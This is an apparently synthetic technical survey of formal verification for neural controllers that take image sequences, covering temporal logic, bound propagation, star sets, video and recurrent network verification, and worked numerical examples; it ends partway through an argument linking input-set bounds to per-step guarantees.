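# Verifying temporal properties of neural controllers that take image sequences

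## Controllers that read images, and what can be proved about them

A neural controller is a neural network whose output drives a machine. Many take images straight from a camera and output a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers train them from examples or by trial and error in a simulator, which produces thousands or millions of numerical weights but no readable rule. Formal verification is one way to find out what such a network can do. It analyzes the weights to try to prove that the output stays within stated limits for every image in a defined set, including images no camera has recorded. Most requirements on a vehicle are temporal properties, meaning that they involve time. For example, the vehicle must stay in its lane at every moment, or stop before it reaches an obstacle. Proving temporal properties is harder than bounding the output for a single image, and harder still when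 the network reads a sequence of images.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) built a simulated car that keeps its lane with one front camera, using the open driving simulator CARLA. Five times a second, a network turns the current colour image into a steering command, while a conventional controller holds the speed at 20 mph, or about 8.9 metres per second. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide with its mirrors, so the car's centre can drift 0.668 metres to either side before some part of the car leaves the lane. The smallest of their networks reads an image of 84 by 28 pixels and has 5,152 neurons. They deliberately made it tiny for driving software because proofs about larger networks take more computation.

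### One frame, several frames, or a memory

Controllers differ in how much of the past they use. At time step t, o(t) is the frame (the camera image) and u(t) is the command.

- A single-frame controller uses the current image only: u(t) = C(o(t)).
- A window controller reads the last k frames together: u(t) = C(o(t−k+1), …, o(t)).
- A recurrent controller reads one frame at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state h, from each step to the next: h(t) = g(h(t−1), o(t)) and u(t) = q(h(t)).

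The controller for the car in CARLA reads a single frame, which shows where the car sits in the lane and which way it points, but not how fast it moves. Two cars at the same spot and the same angle, one at 5 metres per second and one at 30, record practically the same picture, though they need different steering. The shift of the lane markings between two frames taken 0.2 seconds apart shows how quickly the car is drifting. Velocity is also missing from single images of CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance a pole. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CartPole's state by the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each, and an image shows only the position and the angle.

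A controller can get around this and still use a single frame if it also receives other sensor readings. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, study an emergency braking system whose network estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle from one image and then receives the car's own speed as a number. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that such readings can be added to the image as extra pixels. This works for quantities the vehicle already measures, but the speed of a pedestrian or another car has to come from another source, and a sequence of images is an obvious one.

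Controllers that take image sequences are harder to verify than those that take single images. One 84 by 28 colour image contains 7,056 numbers and a window of five contains 35,280, and a proof has to account for variation in all of them. A recurrent controller has a small input at each step, but every command then depends on every image since the start of the drive.

### The loop through the camera

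The car's steering changes its position, its position changes the next image, and the next image changes the steering. For a single-frame controller the whole cycle fits in one line:

s(t+1) = f( s(t), C( P( s(t) ) ) )

Here s is the state of the vehicle, which for the lane-keeping car is its offset from the lane centre and its heading. P is the camera, which turns a state into an image, and C is the controller. The vehicle dynamics, f, give the next state from the current state and the controller's command. Real images depend on more than the state, so Cai and colleagues add an environment term for weather, the appearance of the car ahead and other objects on the road. Nobody can write down P for a real camera on a real road, so closed-loop proofs use a camera model instead.

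Closed-loop analysis studies this whole equation, while open-loop analysis studies C alone. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines open-loop analysis as checking whether the network's output on a specified set of inputs meets a criterion. For the lane-keeping car, an open-loop result might be that the steering command stays within one degree of its clear-weather value for every density of fog on a given bend. This is useful, but it does not determine the car's position. A small error with the same sign in every frame can carry the car out of its lane, while a large error in one frame may do no harm if the next few frames correct it. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) likewise notes that finding failures of the vision component in isolation does not determine whether the whole system is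 safe.

The equation changes when the controller has memory. If the controller reads the last k frames, the next state depends on the last k states, so a proof must track all k together. For a recurrent controller, the proof must track the vehicle state and the hidden state together.

### Testing, proof and the three verdicts

A proof can cover every input in a set, including inputs that no test has run. Ghalan and colleagues examined their car at 133 points along an urban road and let the strength of fog, darkness or low sun vary freely at each. Even ten strengths per point would make 10^133 combinations, far too many to drive. A few minutes of calculation on one graphics processor covered all of them and every strength in between. They used a form of bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network's layers and computes a range that must contain the output.

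That range is usually too wide, and a very small network is enough to see why. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives one with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let both inputs range over [0, 1]. Term by term, the first ReLU lies in [0, 1], the second in [0, 1], and the third is 0, so the sum lies in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. The calculation has lost track of the fact that x₂ is the same number in both places: the first term reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and then the second term is 0 too. The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation, a set that contains everything possible and perhaps more.

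Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. This is true, but the interval [0, 2] is too wide to prove it. Splitting the range of x₂ in half gives tighter bounds. For x₂ between 0 and 0.5, the terms add up to at most 1 + 0.5, and for x₂ between 0.5 and 1, to at most 0.5 + 1. The output is therefore at most 1.5 over the whole range. Verifiers for real networks use much the same method on a larger scale, called branch and bound.

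A verifier can therefore return three verdicts. The property is *verified* if the over-approximation lies within the limits, and *falsified* if the verifier has found a concrete input that breaks them. Otherwise it is *unresolved*, meaning the calculation could not determine whether the car is safe. Cai and colleagues divided their braking system's possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 small boxes, or cells, and checked each one. In the hardest setting, simulation found collisions from 3,463 cells, proofs covered 2,669, and 3,868 stayed unresolved. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later resolved every cell of that benchmark with a better procedure. They call a cell falsified if one confirmed run from it violates the property, even if other starting points in it are safe. Geng and colleagues'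 corresponding verdict, "violating", is stricter because it requires every starting point in the cell to fail.

A method is sound if it never returns "verified" for a property that is false of the model analysed. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with "verified" or "falsified". Over-approximation preserves soundness but gives up completeness. Branch and bound can restore completeness for many networks but takes more computing time. Bollig's notes cover the undecidability of the emptiness problem for recurrent networks. When input sequences may have any length, no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network whether it accepts at least one sequence. If the number of steps is fixed, a recurrent network with ReLU neurons can be rewritten as a larger network without recurrence, for which complete methods exist.

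A sound verification result holds for the model of the system, including whatever represents the camera in that model. Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee carries over to the real system to the extent that the model of the sensor and scene is faithful.

### Writing down requirements over time

Temporal properties need a precise language. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and it suits vehicles well. Its formulas are true or false of a run, the sequence of states that the system passes through, and three operators do most of the work:

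- "always φ" holds if φ is true at every step;
- "eventually φ" holds if φ is true at some step;
- "φ until ψ" holds if ψ is true at some step and φ at every step before it.

If y is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, lane keeping can be written as always (|y| ≤ 0.668). A cautious recovery could be (speed ≤ 5) until (|y| ≤ 0.1). Operators can also be nested, as in Bollig's example of a controller requirement, which puts an "eventually" inside an "always": whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it falls back below the threshold in the near future. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) specifies an aircraft landing with two formulas: eventually the altitude and the pitch angle are both zero, and always the position along the runway is at most 3,000 metres.

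Signal temporal logic adds explicit time limits and works on real-valued quantities. A formula's robustness value measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for computing this value. A basic condition μ(s) ≥ 0 has the value μ(s). "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. For "φ until ψ", each step in the interval is assigned the smaller of ψ's value at that step and φ's lowest value before it, and the formula's value is the largest of these results.

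Suppose the car's offsets at steps 0 to 3 are 0.10, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.20 metres. The margins to the lane limit are 0.568, 0.318, 0.168 and 0.468, so "always within the lane" has robustness 0.168, the smallest margin. The formula "at some step from 1 to 3, |y| ≤ 0.15" has robustness −0.05, because the smallest offset in those steps is 0.20, which exceeds the bound by 0.05. The conjunction of the two formulas has the lower robustness, −0.05, so the run fails.

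The margin matters for proof as well as for grading runs. A verifier can bound the robustness over all runs from a cell, and Geng and colleagues read their verdicts directly from the two ends. If the lower bound is at least zero, every run satisfies the formula. If the upper bound is negative, every run violates it, and if zero lies between them the cell is unknown. Hashemi and colleagues go further and turn the formula into network layers, since

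min(x, y) = ½ [ ReLU(x+y) − ReLU(−x−y) − ReLU(x−y) − ReLU(y−x) ]

and a similar identity gives the maximum. When the controller and the vehicle model are also ReLU networks, a temporal formula over a fixed number of steps becomes a question about the range of a single output number, and their method is then sound and complete. Their controllers read state vectors, not images.

Temporal properties come in two basic types. A safety property rules out something bad, such as leaving the lane, and any run that violates it does so permanently at a definite step. A liveness property requires something good without a deadline, such as eventually returning to the lane centre, so no finite stretch of driving can show that it has failed. "Brakes within one second" contains an "eventually", but it is a safety property because one second is enough to expose a violation. The same is true of every formula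 with a fixed time horizon, so a finite calculation can settle many useful requirements. "Always" without a time limit is still safety, but a proof must cover infinitely many steps at once, for instance through an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step can leave.

### Where the published proofs lie

Most closed-loop proofs for camera-based controllers concern networks that read one frame. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) combined a trained image generator with the controller of a taxiing aircraft. Santa Cruz and Shoukry studied landing, Estornell and colleagues studied a set of balancing and swinging tasks, and Cai, Geng, Akinwande and their colleagues studied emergency braking among other tasks. In all of these studies, the controller computes each command from the current image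 and at most a speed reading.

Work on true sequences is mostly open loop. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) studies video classifiers that combine layers for single frames with recurrent layers for motion, and bounds how far a video can change before its label might change. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verification tool that represents a set of videos as one object, with height, width, colour and frame number as its dimensions, and proves that a classifier gives every video in the set the same label. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) reduces the verification of recurrent networks to that of non-recurrent ones. None of these papers involves a vehicle whose next image depends on the network's last output. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent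 Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) comes closest to this case. It computes exactly which states a recurrent controller can lead to in closed loop, but the controller reads the state directly instead of an image.

Two obstacles probably account for much of the divide, and the first is the size of the state space. For the taxiing aircraft, Cai and colleagues divided two state variables into a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 cells. A window of five frames involves five such pairs, and a grid equally fine over all ten variables would have about 10^21 cells. A sensible method would use the way the dynamics tie successive states together, but the growth would still be a problem.

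The other obstacle is the camera model. Akinwande and colleagues let conditions such as lighting vary independently at every step, which is conservative but harmless for a single-frame controller. A window controller reads the differences between frames, so it could respond to flicker that no real scene would produce as if it were motion. Verifying it requires a model of whole image sequences, and Cai and colleagues list video generators among the extensions that still need better scalability. An engineer with a five-frame lane-keeping network can therefore bound its steering over a set of sequences, or prove where the car will go under a single-frame controller, but none of these works does both for the same network.

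## Sets of image sequences and the output bounds computed over them

An output bound holds only for a particular input set, so the choice of set determines what a proof establishes. For example, a window controller might read five colour frames of 84 by 28 pixels, or 35,280 numbers. Let x be a recorded window, with every number scaled between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and let x′ be an altered version of it. The input set consists of every x′ that the proof must cover.

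### Which altered windows to include

The most common choice lets each pixel value vary independently by up to ε, so that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. This set covers faint sensor noise, but it also includes windows that no camera would record, such as one in which each pixel brightens whenever its neighbours darken, frame after frame. A small ε excludes ordinary motion. Suppose the road has brightness 0.3 and the lane marking 0.9. If the marking moves sideways by one pixel, some values change by 0.6, so the set includes the movement only if ε is at least 0.6. But at ε = 0.3 the set already includes a picture in which the road and marking both have brightness 0.6 and the marking has vanished. No controller could steer by that picture, so a bound over the set would be too wide to use.

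Many real disturbances, such as dirt on a lens, persist from frame to frame. A set of shared disturbances adds the same pattern δ to every frame: x′(t) = x(t) + δ, with |δⱼ| ≤ ε. The five-frame window then has 7,056 free numbers instead of 35,280. *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a more general version that limits each number in the disturbance, requires chosen pairs of numbers to be equal, and holds the rest at zero. This version can represent a sticker on a road sign. In the paper's benchmark, ST-Bench, an object detector draws a box around each object in every frame, and the disturbance may change only the pixels inside the boxes.

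A shared disturbance cannot flicker, but it can still be an arbitrary speckle that no dirt or sticker would produce. The set omits sensor noise, which differs between frames. It also handles approaching objects poorly, because a sign covers more pixels as the car gets closer and no fixed pairing of pixels follows it exactly. For the same ε, shared disturbances are a subset of independent ones, so any property proved for independent disturbances also holds for shared ones, although Varghese and colleagues describe shared disturbances as the richer threat.

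Another approach changes the motion in a video instead of its brightness. Optical flow assigns each pixel a displacement (dx, dy) between two consecutive frames, assuming that the pixel keeps its brightness as it moves. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska extract the flow between each pair of adjacent frames, alter it by a bounded amount, and apply the altered flow to the original frames. The resulting set of videos can include one in which a lane marking moves slightly faster than it did in the recording. However, each pixel's displacement can change separately, so the set also includes videos in which the road tears and ripples. It omits changes that are not motion, such as a shadow falling across the lane or a car appearing from behind a hedge.

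### Star sets and VolumeStar

A star set can describe pixel intervals, shared disturbances and many sets in between. It has the form

x′ = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, with P a ≤ q.

The centre c is usually the recorded input. Each generator vᵢ is an array of the same size that represents one direction of change, and the coefficient aᵢ sets how much of that change to add. The matrix P and vector q express linear constraints on the coefficients. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) applied this form to images in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* by making the centre and generators arrays indexed by height, width and colour channel.

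VolumeStar, introduced as VideoStar in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025), adds frame number as a fourth dimension. For the five-frame window, the centre and every generator are 28 × 84 × 3 × 5 arrays. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) also uses star sets for sensor data without images, in an array with one row per measured quantity and one column per time step.

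The generators determine which set results:

- For independent pixel intervals, each of the 35,280 generators is 1 at one pixel value in one frame and 0 elsewhere, with |aᵢ| ≤ ε.
- For a shared disturbance, each of the 7,056 generators is 1 at the same place in all five frames.
- For a change in overall brightness, a single generator is 1 everywhere.

Constraints between coefficients can limit flicker. If a₁ and a₂ control the same pixel in consecutive frames, adding |a₁ − a₂| ≤ 0.001 allows the pixel to change gradually but not suddenly. The published VolumeStar experiments use the simpler constraint |aᵢ| ≤ ε.

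Star sets are convex, so a star set that contains two videos also contains every weighted average of them. If the videos show a lane marking in two different positions, the set also contains videos with two faint markings. The linear blends between two rendered images, which later proofs about steering use, form a star set with a single generator. Star sets cannot exactly represent curved families of images, such as all views from a turning car, but an image generator with latent inputs can describe some of them.

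Star sets suit neural networks because many layers are linear apart from a constant. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, part of the documentation for the verification tool NNV, gives the rule for a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter of weights over its input. To compute the exact output set, the verifier applies the filter to the centre and each generator separately, adds the layer's constant term only to the centre, and leaves the constraints unchanged. *NNV* (2020) explains that linear maps and cuts by a plane are easier to compute for star sets than for general polyhedra.

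### Computing a bound by hand

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how the methods differ. Its input is a "video" of two frames with one pixel each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 10. The recorded value is 5 in both frames and each may vary by 1, so x₁ and x₂ lie in [4, 6]. The network has two hidden neurons and one output, which could be a steering correction in degrees:

n₁ = x₂ − x₁
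n₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 10
u = 2 ReLU(n₁) + ReLU(n₂)

The first neuron responds when the pixel gets brighter between frames, and the second when the two frames together are brighter than the recording. The true range of u is [0, 4]. Raising x₂ never lowers u, so u reaches its maximum at x₂ = 6, where u = 2(6 − x₁) + (x₁ − 4) = 8 − x₁. This is largest at x₁ = 4.

**Interval arithmetic** gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit. A linear layer transforms the interval's centre as it would an ordinary input, and the new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Both n₁ and n₂ have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], so u lies in [0, 2·2 + 2] = [0, 6]. The upper limit is again too high, because n₁ reaches 2 only when x₁ is 4 and n₂ only when x₁ is 6, so they cannot both reach 2 for the same input.

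**Linear envelopes** keep the dependence on x₁ and x₂. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input n lies in [L, H]. If the interval does not cross zero, ReLU is itself a straight line there and needs no approximation. If it does cross zero, the neuron is undecided, and the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve:

ReLU(n) ≤ H(n − L)/(H − L)

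For the interval [−2, 2], this is ½(n + 2). Substituting it into the output and working back to the pixels gives

u ≤ (n₁ + 2) + ½(n₂ + 2) = 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 2.

The largest value is 9 − 2 − 2 = 5, at x₂ = 6 and x₁ = 4. Substituting before choosing the worst pixel values forces x₁ to take the same value in both neurons, which lowers the upper bound from 6 to 5.

The lower line can be s·n for any slope s between 0 and 1. With s = 0, the lower bound on the output is 0, which is exact. With s = ½, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, the calculation gives 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 5 ≥ −2. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses the parallel line, which gives a looser bound in this example but a tighter one in others.

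In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer from the output to the input. When computing an upper bound on the output, it uses the lower line for any neuron with a negative coefficient. To draw the lines, the verifier needs L and H for every undecided neuron, and CROWN finds them with a separate backward calculation for each neuron.

**Star sets** give the same answer here. The verifier writes x₁ = 5 + a₁ and x₂ = 5 + a₂, with both coefficients in [−1, 1], so n₁ = a₂ − a₁ and n₂ = a₁ + a₂ exactly. For each undecided ReLU, it adds a new variable b for the output, with the constraints b ≥ 0, b ≥ n and b ≤ ½(n + 2). It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to show that 2b₁ + b₂ lies in [0, 5]. In deeper networks, star sets can give tighter bounds than one pair of lines per neuron because all the constraints apply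 together, but each bound requires solving another linear program.

### Splitting cases, and the cost of exact answers

The bound of 5 is still above the true maximum of 4. A verifier can close this gap with branch and bound, this time by splitting an undecided neuron into two cases instead of splitting an input range.

Splitting on n₂ gives the exact answer, 4. If n₂ ≥ 0, its ReLU equals n₂, and the upper bound becomes (n₁ + 2) + n₂ = 2x₂ − 8, which is at most 4. If n₂ ≤ 0, its ReLU is 0 and the bound is n₁ + 2, which is also at most 4. Splitting on n₁ instead leaves the bound at 5, because in the case n₁ ≥ 0 it is 2n₁ + ½(n₂ + 2), which reaches 5 at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 6. The choice of neuron to split therefore matters a great deal, and good verifiers spend much of their effort on it.

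The verifier can also split the input set. If it cuts the range of x₁ into pieces of width w and applies interval arithmetic to each, the largest upper limit is 4 + w. Two equal pieces give 5 and ten give 4.2. Splitting works well for a set with two or three free numbers, such as the strength of fog and the height of the sun. But halving the range of each of 35,280 independent pixel values would produce 2^35,280 pieces.

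Splitting neurons can fail for the same reason, since n undecided neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Finding an exact bound is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. A ReLU network can encode this problem:

- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
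- A clause such as "a or not b" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b)), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails.
- For each variable a, the network subtracts a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

With m clauses, the largest possible output is m exactly when some choice satisfies them all. A fast method for computing exact bounds would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, which computer scientists have tried and failed to do for decades.

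Exact star-set analysis can split one set into many. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest number in each small block of an image. In their example, one pixel in a 2 by 2 block is 4 + a, with a in [−2, 2], and the largest of the other pixels is 3. The output is 4 + a when a ≥ −1 and 3 when a ≤ −1, so one star set becomes two. In the worst case, every block multiplies the number of sets by four. A single 84 by 28 grey image has 588 blocks, so pooling it could produce 4^588 sets, or about 10^354. The approximate version keeps one set and adds a variable b for the block's output, with b ≥ 4 + a, b ≥ 3 and b ≤ 6.

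Solving the linear programs also takes time. Tran and colleagues estimate that finding the exact range of every number in a 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours at a hundredth of a second per program. Their tool first computes rough ranges from the limits on the coefficients alone, which rules out most candidates for the largest number in a block. It then solves programs only for the remaining candidates.

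Even on small networks, an exact method can prove fewer cases than an approximate one because it runs out of time. Tumlin and colleagues tested both versions on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance that take five numbers as input instead of an image. For one property and 20 test cases, the exact method proved 8, found 3 violations and exceeded the 15-minute limit on 9. The approximate method proved 10, found 3 violations and left 7 unresolved, taking 0.69 seconds on average.

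For larger networks, the tool NNV3 has a statistical mode. It runs the network on thousands of sampled inputs and constructs a set that should contain the output for nearly all new inputs from the same distribution. On the object detector TinyYOLO, 9,230 samples per property supported 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. This can be good evidence, but a fault that occurs in one input out of 10,000 could lie entirely within the uncovered 0.1%.

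### Filters that span several frames

Networks that take short videos as input often use 3D convolutions, whose filters span several frames as well as height and width. A filter can detect motion by subtracting one frame from another. The bounding methods apply unchanged, but the choice of input set matters more than for a single image.

The output of a filter with weight −1 on a pixel in one frame and +1 on the same pixel in the next can change by up to 2ε if each frame has its own disturbance of up to ε. If both frames share one disturbance, it cancels and the output does not change. In general, independent disturbances change a first-layer filter's output by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For a shared disturbance, Varghese and colleagues add up each pixel's weights over the frames before taking absolute values, which gives the exact range of each neuron's input in that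 layer.

The effect is large in the two-pixel network. When x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, n₁ is always 0 and only n₂ varies. Interval arithmetic then gives u ∈ [0, 2], which is exact, compared with [0, 6] for independent frames. A controller that relies on motion has many neurons like n₁, so including unrealistic flicker in the input set loosens its bounds the most.

The measured gain was smaller. On a digit-recognition network with ten frames, Varghese and colleagues' first-layer intervals were about 1.2 times tighter than ordinary ones, and later layers kept roughly the same advantage. The filters in that network probably subtract one frame from another only a little. The formula adds no further tightening after the first ReLU, because each neuron then has a separate interval with no link to the shared disturbance. Linear envelopes and star sets can preserve that link, since they express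 later layers in terms of the original disturbance.

CROWN's backward calculation needs more memory because it stores a coefficient for each pair of neurons in the two layers it connects. Five frames instead of one can make each layer about five times as large and the number of pairs about 25 times as large. Varghese and colleagues ran out of memory with CROWN on all their networks, even though their graphics cards had 48 gigabytes each. One of these networks reads only five frames of 8 by 8 pixels, or 320 numbers, so their software may have contributed to the problem. They instead used CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less memory because it bounds the hidden neurons by interval arithmetic and runs one backward calculation from the output.

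### What verifiers have proved about video classifiers

The experiments on real video networks use classifiers, which assign a clip to one of several categories. A clip counts as robust if the network assigns every video in the input set to the same category.

Wu and Kwiatkowska published the first such work in 2019. They looked for the maximum safe radius, the distance from a clip's optical flow to the nearest altered flow that changes the category. They replaced the continuous space of flows with a grid fine enough that the category could not change between a grid point and its surroundings. This relied on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast each category's score can change with the input. The grid was far too large to search exhaustively. For one pair of 84 by 28 frames, allowing each pixel's flow to take one step up, one step down or none gives about 10^1122 combinations.

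Wu and Kwiatkowska treated the search as a cooperative game in which one player picks a pair of frames and the other picks the pixels to alter. A gradient-based search lowered the upper bound on the safe radius by finding altered clips that were closer to the original but still changed the category. An A* search raised the lower bound. The user could stop at any time and read both bounds, but only the lower one is a guarantee. Most later verifiers compute bounds over sets of pixel values instead of using the game.

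Varghese and colleagues quote VideoStar's results on 215 clips of German traffic signs, each made by repeating a still image 16 times with small shifts. With pixel changes of up to 1/255, or one brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit camera, VideoStar proved 91.16% of the clips robust and took 222 seconds per clip on average. At 3/255, it proved 57.21%, in 1,044 seconds per clip. Varghese and colleagues report 91.2% at 3/255 on the same kind of clips, in 0.17 seconds, but they used a different network and a version of their method that samples points instead of covering the whole set. As they acknowledge, this gives an estimate and not a proof, so their 91.2% does not measure the same thing as VideoStar's 57.21%.

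VideoStar is now part of NNV3 under the name VolumeStar. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on four-frame clips in which a handwritten digit grows larger. At each of three perturbation sizes (1/255, 2/255 and 3/255), it proved 7 of 10 clips robust and left 3 unresolved, taking about 36 seconds per clip. They present this as showing feasibility, and ten clips are too few to give a precise success rate. More frames and larger images add generators, which increases memory use and running time.

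For one of their larger tests, Varghese and colleagues took the Udacity steering dataset, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, grouped them into clips of 30 frames, and replaced the steering angle with three categories. The table gives the percentage of clips that each method certified, for the driving network and for one that recognises five human activities in the UCF-101 video collection.

| Network and method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
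|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Steering, CROWN-IBP | 0 | 0 | 5.61 | 84.24 |
| Steering, shared patches | 7.24 | 84.24 | 84.24 | 84.24 |
| Activities, intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.03 |
| Activities, CROWN-IBP | 0 | 0 | 2.07 | 49.93 |
| Activities, shared patches | 2.6 | 12.3 | 19.36 | 61.9 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so interval arithmetic certified nothing even for changes too small for an 8-bit camera to record. The rows for shared patches, which combine the exact first-layer formula with a Lipschitz bound on the rest of the network, show much better results. The steering network classified 84.24% of unaltered clips correctly, and at ε = 0.01 the method certified as many clips as that. But these rows cover only disturbances inside small patches, so part of the advantage may come from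 a smaller input set rather than tighter bounds.

Much larger video networks cannot yet be strictly verified. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025) checks whether large 3D networks are robust to geometric changes to the images in long clips from UCF-101 and Kinetics, another video dataset. Its heuristic search could in principle wrongly report a network as robust, although the paper reports no such errors on a large set of test problems. A safety argument could use such results as strong test evidence.

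### Recurrent networks

A verifier can bound a recurrent network's output after m steps by unrolling it into a feedforward network with m copies of the hidden layer. Errors in the bounds at one step carry into the next through the hidden state, so they can build up as the sequence gets longer.

This can happen even without a ReLU. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, each in [−1, 1], and every step rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Rotation does not change distances, so neither number can exceed √2. But at each step interval arithmetic draws a new upright box around the rotated one, and each box is √2 times as wide as the last. After ten steps, the computed interval for each number is [−32, 32].

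Linear envelopes avoid this problem because they combine the ten rotations before taking limits, but they lose accuracy at undecided ReLUs. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU curve is widest at zero, where it equals −LH/(H − L). For the interval [−2, 2] the gap is 1, and for [−4, 4] it is 2. Wider gaps at one step widen the intervals at the next, which widens the gaps there too.

Lin and Hong reduce this error by splitting a few neurons. Their verifier first computes ordinary linear bounds. If these are too loose to prove the property, it ranks the undecided neurons with SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output. It keeps the top five and splits the earliest first, because a tighter bound at an early step tightens the bounds at every later step. In their example, the correct category's score is at least 0.18 but another category's could be as high as 0.21,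 so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron at the first step gives two cases. The bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one case, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, so the correct category scores higher in both and the proof succeeds.

The main experiments used small recurrent networks trained on two kinds of sequence: still images from CIFAR-10, fed to the network piece by piece, and pen strokes from handwritten digits. For each of 50 samples, the permitted disturbance was raised in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, and splitting was then tried at that size. The table shows how many of the 50 samples splitting recovered in networks with 64 hidden neurons. ReLU and tanh are alternative activation functions, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve.

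| Data | Time steps | Recovered, ReLU | Recovered, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pieces | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| Image pieces | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| Image pieces | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| Image pieces | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 | 6 |

Splitting recovers fewer samples as sequences get longer, with small exceptions. Lin and Hong attribute this to the fixed number of splits, and the neuron counts support their explanation. The 64 hidden neurons are copied at each step, giving 512 copies over 8 steps and 2,048 over 32, but the verifier considers five of them in either case. More splits would probably recover more samples, but each additional split could double the computation. The gains may also be small, because a recovered sample is one whose guarantee extends to the next disturbance size, which may be only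 0.001 larger.

They also tested LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what stays in memory. Each gate adds another curve that the verifier has to approximate. Across four network sizes, splitting recovered 112 of 176 failed samples at two time steps but only 42 of 200 at seven. None of these experiments goes beyond 45 steps, while a recurrent lane-keeping network running at five frames per second would take 300 steps every minute.

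### From a category to a steering command

All of this work on video and recurrent networks proves that the predicted category stays the same, whereas verifying a controller requires bounds on a number. The calculations are nearly the same. For a classifier, the verifier bounds each category's score and checks that the lowest possible score of the correct category exceeds the highest possible score of every other. For a controller, the verifier can skip this comparison and report the interval for the command, as in the two-pixel example. If the output layer uses tanh to limit the steering angle, the verifier applies tanh to both ends of the interval.

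Success rates for verifying image classifiers do not carry over to controllers that output a steering angle. A classifier with scores of 8 and 1 keeps its category even if each score is off by 3, so loose bounds are good enough, but an uncertainty of 3 degrees in a steering command could be far too much. However, a classifier proof can fail when the angle is almost exactly on the border between "straight" and "left", because a tiny change then switches the category even though it barely changes the steering command.

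In the Udacity results, a proof that a clip stays in the "left" category still allows the steering angle to be anywhere in that category, from a slight correction to a sharp turn. To make the result useful for control, an engineer would have to train the same network to output an angle and then report the width of the proved interval at each ε. The proportion of clips that pass would then depend on the limit the engineer chooses, such as one degree either side of the undisturbed command.

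## From a bound on every input to a property that holds at every time step

An interval for the steering command covers one set of windows, but most requirements cover a whole drive. For a window controller, a short argument connects the two. Let W be a set of windows and suppose that two conditions hold:

1. The controller's output lies in [l, u] for every window in W.
2. Every window that can occur during operation lies in W.

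Then the output lies in [l, u] at every time step, however long the controller runs. At any step t, the window lies in W by condition 2, so the output lies in [l, u] by condition 1.

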